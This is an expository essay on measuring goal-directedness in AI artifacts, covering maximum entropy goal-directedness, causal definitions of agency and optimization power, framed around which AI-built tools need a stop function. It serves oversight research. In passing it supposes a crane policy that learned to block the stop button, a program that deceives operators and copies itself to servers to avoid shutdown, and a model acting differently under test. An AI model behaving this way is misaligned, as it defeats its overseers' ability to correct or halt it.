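Suppose an ordinary script on the mouse's grid always moves right. If the cheese is on a random side, the script reaches it half the time. Predicting that the script moves toward the cheese with probability *p* gives an average log probability of 0.5 ln *p* + 0.5 ln(1 − *p*). This is highest at *p* = 0.5, which is the uniform guess, so the script's MEG is 0. If the cheese is always on the right, the script always reaches it and gets the maximum score.

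Suppose a two-line rule goes left if the cheese is on the left and otherwise goes right. It always gets the cheese and scores 0.69. A planner that simulates both moves and picks the better one makes exactly the same moves. The formula contains only the policy, so the planner also scores 0.69.

| Behaviour | Position of the cheese | MEG (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Heads for the cheese 80% of the time | Random | 0.19 |
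| Always heads for the cheese | Random | 0.69 |
| Script that always goes right | Random | 0 |
| Script that always goes right | On the right 80% of the time | 0.19 |
| Script that always goes right | Always on the right | 0.69 |
| Two-line if-then rule | Random | 0.69 |
| Planner with the same moves as the rule | Random | 0.69 |

The fixed script can match either mouse if the cheese is in the right place often enough. An overseer can largely prevent this by moving the cheese around. But moving the cheese can't distinguish the if-then rule from the planner, because they behave identically everywhere in this grid. To show that the planner is an agent and the rule is not, someone would need evidence about how they work inside.

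### The CliffWorld experiments

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts in the top left corner and aims for the top right, with a cliff between them along the top row. Wind pushes it one extra square upwards with a probability of 0.3. It earns 10 points in the goal square, loses 10 on the cliff and loses 1 anywhere else. The researchers calculated one score for this known reward and another for the best utility function they could find using a small neural network.

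One experiment mixed random actions into the policy. With 10% random actions, the known-goal score was 2.4. It fell to 0.5 at 40% and was practically zero from 70% upwards. The score for the best goal found also fell, from 26.1 to about 0.1, so a mostly random policy doesn't appear directed at any goal.

In the other experiment the policies were optimal, but the goal region grew longer and so became easier to reach.

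| Length of goal region (squares) | Score for the known goal | Score for the best goal found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The known-goal score falls by more than half, with a small rise at the end. As more policies do well, doing well is weaker evidence of deliberate optimisation. The other column hardly changes, because the policy always heads for the nearest goal squares, and a narrower goal containing only those squares predicts its moves much better.

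Two of these scores matter for an overseer. An optimal policy scored 37.8 for the one-square goal, while one with 10% random actions scored only 2.4 for the environment's reward. The second score is probably low because serious mistakes should be rare under the formula, but a random step beside the cliff is as likely to be disastrous as harmless. A slightly erratic agent can therefore lose most of its known-goal score.

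In the first row of the table, the search found a goal scoring 34.3, although the true goal scores 37.8. MacDermott and colleagues warn that the search can stop at a utility function that isn't the best, so its result is only a lower bound. A high score is therefore informative, but a low one may mean that the search failed.

### The choice of variables and trials

MEG depends heavily on the variables that the observer chooses, as MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge. If the target is the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because some utility function rewards exactly those actions. *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* describes the same problem with expected utility, using the example of a robot that constantly twitches. One can model the robot as maximising expected utility even though it doesn't seem to have a goal. MEG avoids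 this problem only if the observer leaves the actions out of the target. For the same reason, measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs would reveal little.

The opposite error is to leave out the variable the system is pursuing. Suppose a purchasing program keeps within budget but always favours one supplier. If two suppliers charge the same and the observer measures only cost, the program's choice between them contributes nothing to the score. A low score therefore shows only that the measured variables contain little evidence of a goal.

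Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, try to measure goal-directedness without naming a goal. They compare two ways of generating policies. One picks a policy at random, and the other picks a reward function at random and then finds a policy that is nearly optimal for it. They count a policy as more goal-directed the more likely the second method is to produce it, relative to the first. In random test environments with ten states, a classifier could partly tell the two kinds of policy apart, mainly by whether they stayed in the same state. The measure still depends on which reward functions the observer considers typical.

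Even with the right target, the score depends on the conditions of the trial. Suppose two mice follow the same rules in each of two rooms and differ only in which door they choose at the start. In one room they chase a new piece of cheese at each of ten moves, and in the other nothing they do matters. The mouse that enters the room with cheese can score 11 × 0.69, or about 7.6 nats, while the other can score at most 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues explain that two almost identical policies can therefore have arbitrarily different scores, and suggest that measuring behaviour under interventions might help to separate true goals from ones that only happen to fit.

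A trial can also fail to reveal a goal that the system is bad at reaching. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that consistent failure may reflect a lack of capability instead of a lack of goal-directedness. A mouse with a blocked nose scores 0 if it always goes where it believes the cheese is but is right only half the time. One remedy, from *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), is to compare a system's performance with what it could have achieved by using its capabilities fully.

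### Whether goal-directedness can be measured objectively

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that no such measure can be objective, however well its variables are chosen, because it shows only how well a model fits a system. They support this with variations on the mouse example, some of which are much more convincing than others when checked against the formula.

In one variation there is no cheese. The mouse cannot affect whether it gets cheese, so the formula gives it a score of zero. Rajcic and Søgaard argue instead that the definition makes any agent goal-directed towards anything outside its influence, since every way of walking about is equally good for getting cheese. They reply in a footnote that zero is also the highest score available in this grid, which makes all behaviours equally goal-directed. That is true, but they all have the lowest score on the scale. The tie would cause trouble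 only for an overseer who divided each score by the highest one available, since the result would be 0/0.

A stone that "craves" cheese but cannot move also scores zero, and Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the zero-influence theorem may already cover this case. They then replace the cheese with a black hole, which swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. They think whether the theorem applies here depends on how one formalises "affecting" the utility function. But if both moves lead to the same utility, all policies have the same expected utility and the mouse scores zero, whether or not the diagram has an arrow from the move to the outcome. The score changes only if the observer includes the direction of the fall in the target, which is again a choice of variables.

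Their point about granularity is stronger. The mouse might want this piece of cheese or any cheese, and it might not want cheese that it could eat only tomorrow. Suppose the grid has cheddar on one side and brie on the other, placed at random, and the mouse always chooses the cheddar. It scores 0 for the target "gets cheese", because both moves succeed, but 0.69 for "gets cheddar". An observer who had thought only of cheese in general would miss a consistent preference. Taking the highest score over a list of fine-grained targets solves this case, but somebody has to write the list, and any two goals that coincide in every trial will still score the same.

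In the last variation, two mice move at the same time and each observes the other's decision. Each decision therefore influences the other, which creates a loop in the diagram, and MEG requires a causal model without loops. Letting each mouse respond to the other's previous move removes the loop. An overseer could then treat the second mouse as part of the environment and score the first, but the score would hold only for that particular second mouse. If the second mouse learns or bluffs, the first mouse's best move depends on what it thinks the other is thinking, and Rajcic and Søgaard explain that the known ways of modelling this quickly require too much computation. This seriously limits MEG's use on artifacts that negotiate with people or other programs.

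Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside the system doesn't avoid the problem either, because different networks can implement the same goal in very different ways. Xu and Rivera had trained a classifier to tell from a language model's internal activations whether the model had been fine-tuned with feedback on one word fragment per text or on all of them. They treated sparse feedback as a stand-in for goal-directed training, and the classifier still worked on models fine-tuned on a different set of maths problems. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks, and their classifiers did no better than chance at identifying the task from the raw weights. This is weak evidence against inspection in general, since raw weights are much harder to read than activations. Arghal and colleagues later recovered the approximate location of the goal from the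 activations of a language model moving through a grid.

MacDermott and colleagues and Rajcic and Søgaard disagree less about objectivity than they appear to. MacDermott and colleagues describe MEG as the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides, and Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures can be useful tools if their users state the assumptions. Two overseers who agree on the decisions, the targets, the utility functions and the trial should get the same known-goal score. An inheritance rule could therefore fix these choices in advance, but whoever writes the rule would have to justify them, because the formula gives no reason to prefer one target to another.

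### Scores for the five artifacts

MEG can easily give a simple tool like the backup script the maximum score. Suppose the overseer models one decision a night, whether to copy the site plans, and the target is a good second copy. Copying is always the right choice, so the script scores the maximum of 0.69 every night, as does the script that goes right when the cheese is always on the right. To lower the score, the overseer has to include nights on which copying is a mistake. If the plans on the first server are corrupted on half the nights, so that copying them destroys the last good version, the script scores 0. MEG therefore exempts the script only if the overseer designs the trial well.

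Varying the trials doesn't stop the thermostat rule from scoring as goal-directed. The rule turns the heater on when the concrete is cold and off when it is warm, and each of these choices scores 0.69 if the target is a temperature between 10 and 15 degrees. Readings inside that range add nothing when either setting would keep the concrete there. The rule, which is Dennett's degenerate case, thus gets the same score as a sophisticated controller that makes the same choices. If the rule ought to be exempt, this is a false positive that more careful measurement won't remove.

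The route planner's score depends on whether the causal model includes a driver. Suppose one order of the ten deliveries is the shortest and the planner always returns it. If a driver always follows that order, the planner scores 15.1 nats for the target of driving time, which is the logarithm of the number of possible orders. If nobody uses the route, the same code scores 0 because it cannot affect driving time. The score of 15.1 mostly reflects the number of options, so it doesn't mean the planner is over twenty times as much of an agent as the thermostat rule.

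MEG suits the crane policy better than the agents-and-devices test did. It takes into account that a trained policy's mistakes are usually minor, and a longer trial cannot reverse the result, because MEG always compares the goal-based description with chance, never with the full list of weights. The training reward is an obvious choice of utility function, and the training simulator can serve as the environment. A competent crane policy should score high for lifting loads to the right place, even though its parameters no longer change. However, MEG may take too much computation for a realistic crane. MacDermott and colleagues tried it only in small grids and warn that it may be intractable in larger settings.

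The language model that orders building materials should count as an agent, but a careless choice of target can exempt it. Suppose each instruction is equally likely to specify timber or steel, and the model always orders the specified material. If the target is only the material that arrives, a preference for either material predicts the orders no better than chance, and the model scores 0. If the target also includes the instruction, a utility function can reward a match between the two, and the model scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues make this point about any system that receives its goal as an input. The overseer would also have to treat tool calls, rather than words, as the decisions, and include in the target quantities such as cost and each supplier's share of the orders, in case the model pursues something nobody asked for. Measuring this requires a simulated market where other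 policies can also place orders and suppliers respond realistically.

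## The causal definition: does the system adapt when its actions have different effects

MEG gives two programs the same score if they make the same moves, even if only one could adjust when its moves stopped having their usual effects. *Discovering Agents*, by Kenton and colleagues, distinguishes the two because it defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects.

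The first example is a firm that sets its price to maximise profit. If customers became more sensitive to price and the firm learned of this, it would probably choose a different price. The definition also works for a system that makes a single yes-or-no decision, which is too little behaviour for the agents-and-devices test.

### The mouse on the ice

Kenton and colleagues explain the method with another mouse, which starts in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses to go left or right (D). The floor is icy, so its final position (X) is the chosen side with probability 0.75 and the other side with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1, and the mouse cannot see it before moving. The mouse gets a utility (U) of 1 for reaching the cheese and 0 for missing it.

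The choice D influences the position X, which influences the utility U, so the causal graph is D → X → U. But the graph would be the same for a mouse that always goes right out of habit. To tell the two mice apart, Kenton and colleagues give each variable a mechanism variable, which specifies how the variable depends on its direct causes. The mechanism of X is the slip probability, the mechanism of U is the probability that the cheese is on the right, and the mechanism of D is the mouse's policy. An arrow from one mechanism to another means that changing the first would change the second.

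With the original numbers, going right leads to the cheese with a probability of 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. The second term covers the lucky case where the mouse slips left and the cheese is there. The same calculation for other settings gives:

| Slip probability | Probability of cheese on the right | Success if the mouse goes right | Success if it goes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
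| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

A mouse that wants cheese switches to the left if only the ice or only the cheese changes, and keeps going right if both or neither change, while a mouse with a habit goes right in all four cases.

The comparison is fair only if the mouse can find out about the change. A mechanism intervention therefore changes the ice for every trial, so a mouse placed on the grid repeatedly can learn from earlier trials. The experimenter records the mouse's policy once it has stopped changing. Pushing the mouse left once, after it has chosen, would reveal nothing about its policy, because the mouse could not have taken the push into account. With humans, the experimenter can usually describe the change instead.

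### From experiments to decisions and goals

The first algorithm draws the arrows. For each ordered pair of variables, the experimenter holds all the others fixed, varies the first and checks whether the second changes. The mouse example has six variables, including the mechanisms, and therefore 30 ordered pairs. The experimenter may have to test each pair under many settings of the other four variables.

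These experiments show that the mouse's policy responds to both the ice and the location of the cheese, but the ice matters only because slipping affects whether the mouse gets the cheese. To separate goals from means, the algorithm labels an arrow into the policy as "terminal" if it passes two tests.

- The policy must still respond to a variable's mechanism after the experimenter has cut that variable's effects on everything downstream. Suppose the mouse now gets cheese with the same probability wherever it ends up. The slip probability no longer matters and the mouse stops adapting to it, so the arrow from the ice fails. U has nothing downstream, so the arrow from the cheese passes.
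- The policy must stop responding once the experimenter has cut the effects of the decision itself. If the mouse's choice no longer influences where it lands, it has no reason to care where the cheese is. The arrow from the cheese passes this test too.

The second algorithm classifies variables by their terminal arrows. A variable is a decision if a terminal arrow enters its mechanism, and a utility if one leaves its mechanism. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal arrows belong to the same agent. Here the algorithm identifies the mouse's choice as a decision and getting the cheese as its goal, although nobody specified either in advance.

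The same experiments can show what a system is trying to influence, which matters because corrigible systems must not manipulate people. Kenton and colleagues discuss a proposal to make content recommenders safer by rewarding them for clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of real clicks. Under an earlier analysis, such a recommender has no incentive to change the user's opinions. But if its developers trained the user model on past clicks, a change in how people react to content would change the predictions, and therefore the recommendations. The recommender would be adapting to its own influence on people, which Kenton and colleagues count as a sign of goal-directed influence.

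### What the correctness theorem assumes

Kenton and colleagues prove that the two algorithms recover exactly the right decisions, utilities and agents under five assumptions:

1. Each connected group of decisions and utilities belongs to a single agent and contains at least one of each.
2. Agents choose the best available policy in every situation, including after every mechanism intervention.
3. Agents break ties in a fixed order, so they never switch between equally good policies for no reason.
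4. Only the mechanisms of decisions receive terminal arrows.
5. The experimenter can make any variable depend on its direct causes in any deterministic way.

The algorithms can find a decision under weaker conditions, but they may then produce false positives. The model must include the goal or an intermediate step toward it, and the experimenter must be able to make a change that alters the best policy and that the system can respond to.

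The fourth assumption, that there are no false positives, deserves more scrutiny than the others. A false positive is a variable that isn't a decision but whose mechanism receives a terminal arrow. Because the theorem assumes there are none, it gives an overseer no protection in doubtful cases. For example, if the model leaves out the designer's blueprint, a thermometer counts as a decision aimed at correct readings, because the designer would have made a different thermometer for a different scale.

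Breaking the first assumption can cause a false negative. Suppose a purchasing program gives bad reviews to suppliers who deliver late. Writing a review gains the program nothing in itself, but suppliers who know its policy deliver on time. When the experimenter holds the suppliers' policy fixed, as the first algorithm requires, the reviews have no benefit, so the algorithm doesn't detect the decision to write them. Kenton and colleagues describe this failure for agents that can affect their own utility only through another agent's response to their policy. An overseer should be especially concerned about missing programs that work through threats.

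The method is also far from a practical inspection tool. In a comment on Kenton and colleagues' blog post, co-author Tom Everitt wrote that it isn't yet possible to run an algorithm that lists all the agents in an environment. He sees the main value in having an experiment that someone could run in principle, because this makes arguments about agency more precise.

### The five artifacts, with and without their makers

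An overseer could still run a rough version of the experiment on each of the five artifacts by changing what its actions do and seeing whether it adjusts.

| Artifact | Change | What the artifact does | What its maker would have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup script | The copy command now copies in the opposite direction | Overwrites the current plans with the old copy | Written the command the other way round |
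| Thermostat rule | The heater now cools | Cools concrete that is already too cold | Reversed the rule |
| Route planner | A street is now one-way, and a new map shows this | Returns a different route | Supplied the new map |
| Crane policy | The controls for left and right are swapped | Moves loads the wrong way | Trained a different policy |
| Language model with tools | The tools for ordering timber and steel are swapped, and the prompt mentions it | Probably calls the other tool | Written different instructions |

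The third column shows whether each artifact is an agent on its own, and the fourth shows whether it is one together with its creation process. The thermostat and trained policy examples come from Kenton and colleagues. A thermostat would not adapt if its heater cooled the room, so it isn't an agent on its own. But its designers would have built it differently had they known, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Similarly, the training process of a reinforcement learning system is an agent, but the policy it produces generally isn't, because the policy no longer changes. By the same reasoning as for the thermostat, the backup script is an agent only together with its creation process.

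*Emergence of Agency from a Causal Perspective* (Ånestrand, 2024), a master's thesis that Everitt co-supervised, models training in a way that makes the second verdict easier to understand. One graph shows training step by step, with each reward leading to a small update of the policy. Another summarises the system after training has converged, with an arrow directly from the reward mechanism to the policy. For the crane, this arrow stands for thousands of past updates. Once training has stopped, changing the reward no longer affects the policy.

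### A dilemma for the inheritance rule

An overseer who bases an inheritance rule on Kenton and colleagues' definition has to decide whether to judge an artifact alone or together with the AI system that made it. Kenton and colleagues don't discuss such rules, but their verdicts imply that both options have serious problems.

If the overseer judges artifacts alone, every frozen artifact is exempt. This is right for the backup script but worrying for the crane policy. Suppose that during training, pressing the stop button ended the task and reduced the policy's reward. The policy might have learned to keep the crane's arm in front of the button. After training, it would still obstruct the operators this way, even though it could not adapt if someone moved the button.

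Frozen artifacts may remain exempt even when they are combined. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, revise the definition so that it can apply to groups. They point out that every variable is trivially an agent with a constant utility function, since any behaviour is optimal if all outcomes are equally good. A non-trivial agent must behave differently in at least two settings of the other mechanisms. They prove that a group is at most a trivial agent if none of its parts' mechanisms respond to changes in the others, provided that the group-level description meets certain conditions, such as preserving all the information about the group's inputs. A set of frozen crane, excavator and lorry policies could therefore run a building site and remain exempt.

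If the overseer judges each artifact together with its builder, the rule covers nearly everything. A capable AI system would have written a different backup script for a different server, so the script and its builder together adapt. The same is true of any file that an AI system writes for a purpose. The test then no longer serves its purpose of separating agents from tools. It also adds little to existing duties, because the part of the combined system that adapts is the builder, which has to be corrigible anyway.

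Kenton and colleagues lean towards including the maker. They write that the notion of agency relevant to detecting goal-directed behaviour often includes the creation process, and that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from it. This convincingly explains where the crane policy's goal came from. But an inheritance rule also has to specify which artifacts need their own stop function after the builder has gone, and knowing where a goal came from isn't enough to decide that.

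### Possible ways out

One reply is to distinguish a system's own agency from agency it inherits. In the discussion under the blog post by Kenton and colleagues, Everitt suggested the term "proper agents" for systems that are agentic without relying on the evolution, design or training that made them. A thermostat inherits its agency from its designers, and a spinal reflex from evolution. Humans are proper agents because they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again. Everitt called these thoughts half-developed. The distinction gives an overseer clearer language, but a rule limited to proper agents would still exempt the crane policy.

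Another reply is to include the creation process only if it is automated training. The crane policy would then count and the backup script would not, which matches most people's intuitions. But an AI system can write a script by drafting it, running it, and revising it until the result is good enough. This is also trial and error towards a goal, although the system edits text instead of adjusting parameters. An overseer would need a reason to treat a thousand revisions of a controller's code differently from a thousand updates to its weights.

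A time limit seems more promising. In *Agency from a Causal Perspective*, a follow-up to *Discovering Agents*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues treat adaptation as a matter of degree. A person can react to cold within minutes by putting on a coat, but a species needs many generations to evolve thicker fur. They propose measuring how quickly and how well a system adapts, how many changes in its environment it can handle, and how many different goals it can take on. An overseer could therefore ask whether an artifact, along with anything still updating it, adapts within a day. A crane policy that its builder retrains every night would pass, and so would a script that its builder rewrites every night. In both cases the duty to stop on command would sensibly extend to the updating process. But a crane policy that nobody updates would still be exempt, even if it had learned to block the button.

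None of these replies solves the problem with frozen policies, so failing the causal test is not good evidence that an artifact is safe to exempt. Passing it alone is more informative, because an artifact that adjusts when its actions have new effects might also adjust when the operators change how they control it. The overseer could test this directly by changing the effect of the stop button instead of the heater or the ice.

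The two options also require different evidence. Testing an artifact alone takes a simulator and some trial runs. Including the maker means asking it to produce the artifact again for a changed world. This takes little effort for a short script but could take a great deal for a trained policy. The maker might also behave differently if it recognises the request as a test.

### Whether a new map changes the planner's policy

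The route planner returns a new route when it gets a new map, but this might not be adaptation in the required sense. If the map is one of the planner's observations, the planner has a fixed policy that turns maps and deliveries into routes, and a new map is just a new input. If the policy only turns deliveries into routes, and the map is how the planner gets information about the streets, a new map changes the policy. The definition from Jørgensen and colleagues has the same ambiguity, because it depends on whether the probabilities of the system's actions change for given values of their direct causes, and somebody has to decide whether the map is one of these causes.

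Ryan Carey raised the general problem in the discussion of Kenton and colleagues' post. Applying the definition to a physical system requires knowing what counts as a policy and which of its causes represent the system's influence on the world. Carey doubts that these questions have objectively right answers and thinks the definition mainly shows how hard it is to identify agents. Everitt agreed that the method relies on a division of the variables, but pointed to an appendix of the paper that derives this division from repeated trials.

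The appendix describes a program that repeatedly chooses one of several options and receives a reward. Its second choice depends on what happened in the first round. In a single graph that merges the rounds, the way the options produce rewards is a mechanism that the policy responds to. What the program learns between rounds therefore shapes its policy, while what it observes within a round is an input.

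Dividing by rounds makes the verdict on the planner depend on how long a round is. If every request comes with its own map, the map is an input and the planner doesn't adapt. If the same map stays in place for a month of requests, replacing it changes the policy, so the planner does adapt. The answer is definite, but it isn't one an overseer should care about, because the code is the same in both cases.

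The definition would also be too broad if it counted every response to information about the world. Suppose the thermostat rule has a switch that indicates whether its output controls a heater or a cooler, and two extra lines of code reverse the rule when someone flips the switch. The rule then adapts correctly when its output cools the room instead of heating it, but few people would say that two lines of code have made it an agent. The range of changes an artifact can adapt to seems to matter more than whether it can handle any one of them.

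A large enough list of prepared answers could imitate adaptation to any range of changes. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) responds to this objection by arguing that such a lookup table would be infeasible in any complex setting. For example, if 60 streets on the planner's map can each be open or closed, there are 2⁶⁰ possible maps, or about a billion billion. A planner that finds good routes for nearly all of them must be computing the routes from the map.

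*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves the stronger result that, for almost all decision problems of a certain kind, a system that responds well to a large enough set of changes must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. The proof reconstructs the model from the points where the system changes its decision.

Suppose a planner is choosing the faster of two routes. Route A always takes 20 minutes. Route B takes 10 minutes if a bridge is open and 40 if it is closed. An overseer tells the planner that there is an additional chance *m* of the bridge being closed, and gradually raises *m*. If the planner assigns probability *q* to the bridge normally being open, its expected time for route B is 40 − 30*q*(1 − *m*) minutes. It should switch to route A when this reaches 20 minutes, so if it switches at *m* = 1/6, the overseer can infer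 from its choices alone that *q* is 0.8.

The theorem applies only to decisions that don't change the parts of the environment that affect their utility. It fits the planner fairly well, since choosing a route doesn't open or close bridges. It doesn't cover the crane or the language model, whose actions move loads, use up stock and change what they will face next. The theorem also doesn't imply that a system with a causal model is an agent, so a planner that handles every map might still be a tool.

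### Telling a language model about a change

Unlike the crane policy, a language model can adjust to a change that someone describes in its prompt, even though its parameters usually stay fixed while it works. MacDermott and colleagues place language models at the highest of the four levels of adaptation they take from Dennett (learning from others), partly because people can teach them things in the prompt.

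*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) builds on the causal definition to define "functional agency". A system with functional agency can act towards an objective, can represent how its actions relate to outcomes, and adapts when that relation changes. According to the paper, a thermostat cannot adapt, while a language model has "contextual" adaptation because it uses the conversation to adjust its behaviour without changing its parameters. Robotic grippers that update their own parameters and humans who rethink their strategies have more advanced kinds of adaptation.

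Contextual adaptation is a loose category, though. Miehling and colleagues also attribute it to a self-driving car that adjusts its driving to environmental conditions. A car that slows down in the rain is responding to an observation, as is a thermostat that turns on a heater in the cold. If the car's response counts as adaptation, the thermostat's seems to count too. The case is stronger for the language model when the prompt describes a new effect of its actions, such as an order button that now cancels orders.

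*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) draws the line elsewhere, by requiring an agent to have a "policy generator". This requirement excludes a Kubernetes operator, a program that keeps other software in a specified state, because its policy is fixed. It includes systems that pursue a user's objectives by choosing actions as they go and adjusting to feedback, which describes the materials-ordering model well. But a language model with frozen parameters is also a fixed program. Asking whether it has one policy that takes the prompt as input or generates a new policy for each prompt is the same as asking whether the map is one of the planner's inputs.

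There is some evidence that language models respond to the consequences of their actions and not only to familiar instructions. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that legal incentives can influence AI agents, and it comes with an interactive simulation where readers can check how language models adjust when legal incentives change the expected payoffs, even in novel situations. This is the right kind of change for the causal test. But the wording of the prompt could also change a model's behaviour, for example if the word "fine" makes it more cautious whatever the fine applies to.

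The second test for terminal arrows could help separate these explanations. The overseer first tells the materials-ordering model that the timber and steel tools are swapped, and checks that it calls the other tool. The overseer then adds that neither tool is connected, so no order will reach a supplier. If the model responds only to the effects of its actions, the swap should no longer affect which tool it calls.

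With its tools disconnected, the model might still call the one that would have been correct, perhaps out of habit. This would violate the third assumption, which requires the model to break ties the same way each time when its choice has no consequences. The first algorithm would then remove the terminal label from the arrow. If no other terminal arrow led to the decision, the second algorithm would not identify any decision by the model. This habit could therefore exempt the artifact that most clearly ought to count as an agent. An overseer would do better to measure how much the response weakens when the tools are disconnected than to require that it disappear.

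Roman Leventov, another commenter on the post by Kenton and colleagues, objects to the assumption that policies stay the same within a single trial, because agents capable of reflection, including humans, can change their policy after one event. A language model in a loop might start with instructions to buy from the cheapest supplier, read a message halfway through about a supplier's unsafe timber, and choose by different criteria from then on. A test that varies only the opening prompt would miss this change, so the overseer would also have to vary the messages and tool results the model receives while working.

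## Measuring optimization power

The causal definition depends on what a system would do if its actions had different effects. A simpler approach is to look only at the outcome a system achieves and measure how unlikely an outcome at least that good would be by chance. The best-known version comes from *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), a blog post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI.

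### Counting outcomes in bits

The measure needs a list of possible outcomes and a preference ordering, which ranks them from best to worst. The observer finds the share of outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved, then takes minus the base-two logarithm:

optimization power = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good as the one achieved / all outcomes).

The result is in bits, and each halving of the share adds one bit. The second-best of eight outcomes gives a share of 2/8, or 2 bits. A one-in-a-million solution gives 19.9 bits, according to *Optimization* (2026), a wiki page on which Yudkowsky restates the idea.

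| System | Possible outcomes | At least as good | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver that finds the only valid assignment of 100 true-or-false variables | 2¹⁰⁰ | 1 | 100 bits |
| Short script that sorts 52 cards | 52!, or about 8 × 10⁶⁷ | 1 | about 226 bits |
| Mouse that picks the square with the cheese | 2 | 1 | 1 bit |

These scores leave no sensible place for a threshold of agency. A threshold low enough to include the mouse also includes both programs, and one high enough to exempt the sorting script also exempts the other two. The script scores highest because a deck has so many possible orders, although sorting it takes a few lines of code and a fraction of a second. Finding the only valid assignment of 100 variables can take far more computation, but the formula doesn't measure computation.

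Repetition changes the ranking again, because scores on independent tasks add up. A mouse that finds the cheese 226 times in a row matches the sorted deck. A thermostat rule that makes one correct choice a minute matches it in less than four hours. Dividing by the number of tasks removes this effect, but then the mouse scores 1 bit no matter how reliable it is.

For an inheritance rule, low scores are more worrying than high ones, because a dangerous program can score low. A program's only aim might be that nobody presses the stop button tomorrow. If the observer counts two outcomes, pressed and not pressed, the program can score at most 1 bit, even if it deceives every operator and copies itself to a dozen servers to achieve that aim.

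Yudkowsky didn't propose the score as a test of agency. *Measuring Optimization Power* adds a second condition, that no better description makes talk of optimization unnecessary. For example, we can explain a coin that always lands heads without saying it wants to land heads. Yudkowsky reserves "intelligence" for efficient optimization across many domains, so a high score in one domain isn't enough to qualify.

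The restatement in *Optimization* treats optimization as a viewpoint that helps with prediction. It is easier to predict that the chess program Stockfish will win than where it will move next. The path of a ball rolling down a complicated mountain is easier to predict by following each local change of direction. This test excludes the ball but not the sorting script, because someone who doesn't know the order of the cards can easily predict that they will end up sorted, but not which cards the script will swap.

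### Three choices behind every score

The same run of the sorting script can receive very different scores. If the observer records only whether the deck is sorted, there are two outcomes and the script scores 1 bit. If the observer lists every order of the cards but cares only that the red ones come before the black ones, many orders are equally good and the script scores 48.8 bits. It scores the full 226 bits only if the observer lists every order and prefers the sorted one to all others.

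The preference ordering can also make a failure count as a success. A broken script that leaves the deck in a jumble scores 226 bits under an ordering that ranks this jumble first. Yudkowsky discusses the same problem with 30 coin flips, since any sequence of results could be what some mind wanted. The proposed solution is to attribute a goal only if stating the goal, and how well the system pursues it, shortens the whole description of what happens. This is sensible, but it again requires comparing the lengths of descriptions, as Orseau and colleagues did, and the result still depends on the language in which the descriptions are written.

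The remaining choice is what would have happened anyway. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) replaces the plain count with a default distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome if the system does nothing or takes some default action. The score then becomes

−log₂ P(an outcome at least as good, by default).

If half of all decks arrive from the factory already sorted, a sorted deck is worth only about 1 bit.

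A commenter on the post argues that working out the default distribution is "the entire problem". The default has to reflect the surroundings, since getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, but whoever specifies it must already know what makes a task hard. The commenter also imagines two buttons, one that produces the best possible world and one that produces a taco. They are equally easy to press, but pressing the first scores vastly higher. On a building site, a simple script connected to a powerful machine could therefore outscore a clever program with access to very little.

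### Averages, utilities and a dial for power

A single outcome may be lucky, so *Towards Measures of Optimisation* also defines the power of an action as its average score over the outcomes it might produce. A mouse that reaches the cheese 80% of the time gets 1 bit on each success and 0 on each failure, for an average of 0.8. But a mouse that moves at random averages 0.5 bits instead of 0. For a deck of cards, with all possible orders ranked from best to worst without ties, a random shuffle averages about 1.44 bits, which is more than the 1 bit per choice that a mouse gets by always reaching the cheese. MEG handles this better because it gives random behaviour a score of zero.

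Another weakness is that a ranking doesn't show how much better one outcome is than another. The post tries to fix this with a utility function. The observer calculates what share of the default expected utility comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved, instead of what share of the default probability lies on them. Adding a constant to a utility function should not change the result, so the observer measures every utility relative to that of the worst outcome.

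This makes the score depend on an outcome that may never occur. If three equally likely outcomes have utilities 0, 4 and 8, the best one supplies 8/12 of the total, so achieving it scores 0.58 bits. Adding an impossible outcome with a utility of −1,000 changes the share to 1,008/3,012 and raises the score to 1.58 bits, even though nothing about the system has changed. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* describes such an outcome as lowering the score. Here it raises the score, but the paper's objection holds in either direction.

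The post also examines John Wentworth's proposal to turn utilities into probabilities by giving each outcome a weight of 2 to the power of its utility. Maximising expected utility then amounts to minimising a quantity measured in bits. But the difference in bits between two actions equals their difference in expected utility, so doubling all the utilities doubles the optimization power. MEG avoids this by fitting the scale to the behaviour.

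*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) uses optimizing power in the opposite way, as an input to a model. A number *k* controls how far an agent shifts an initial distribution over states of the world towards those it values. At *k* = 0 the distribution is unchanged. As *k* grows, the expected value never falls, and in the limit the probability concentrates on the best states. For the mouse, one could multiply the probability of reaching the cheese by 2^*k* and rescale, which gives a success rate of 80% at *k* = 2. However, the paper notes that there is more than one way to concentrate probability, so an overseer who observes only the 80% cannot infer a unique *k*. This makes *k* much more useful for reasoning about what stronger optimization would do to the world than for inspecting an artifact.

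### Systems that return to a target

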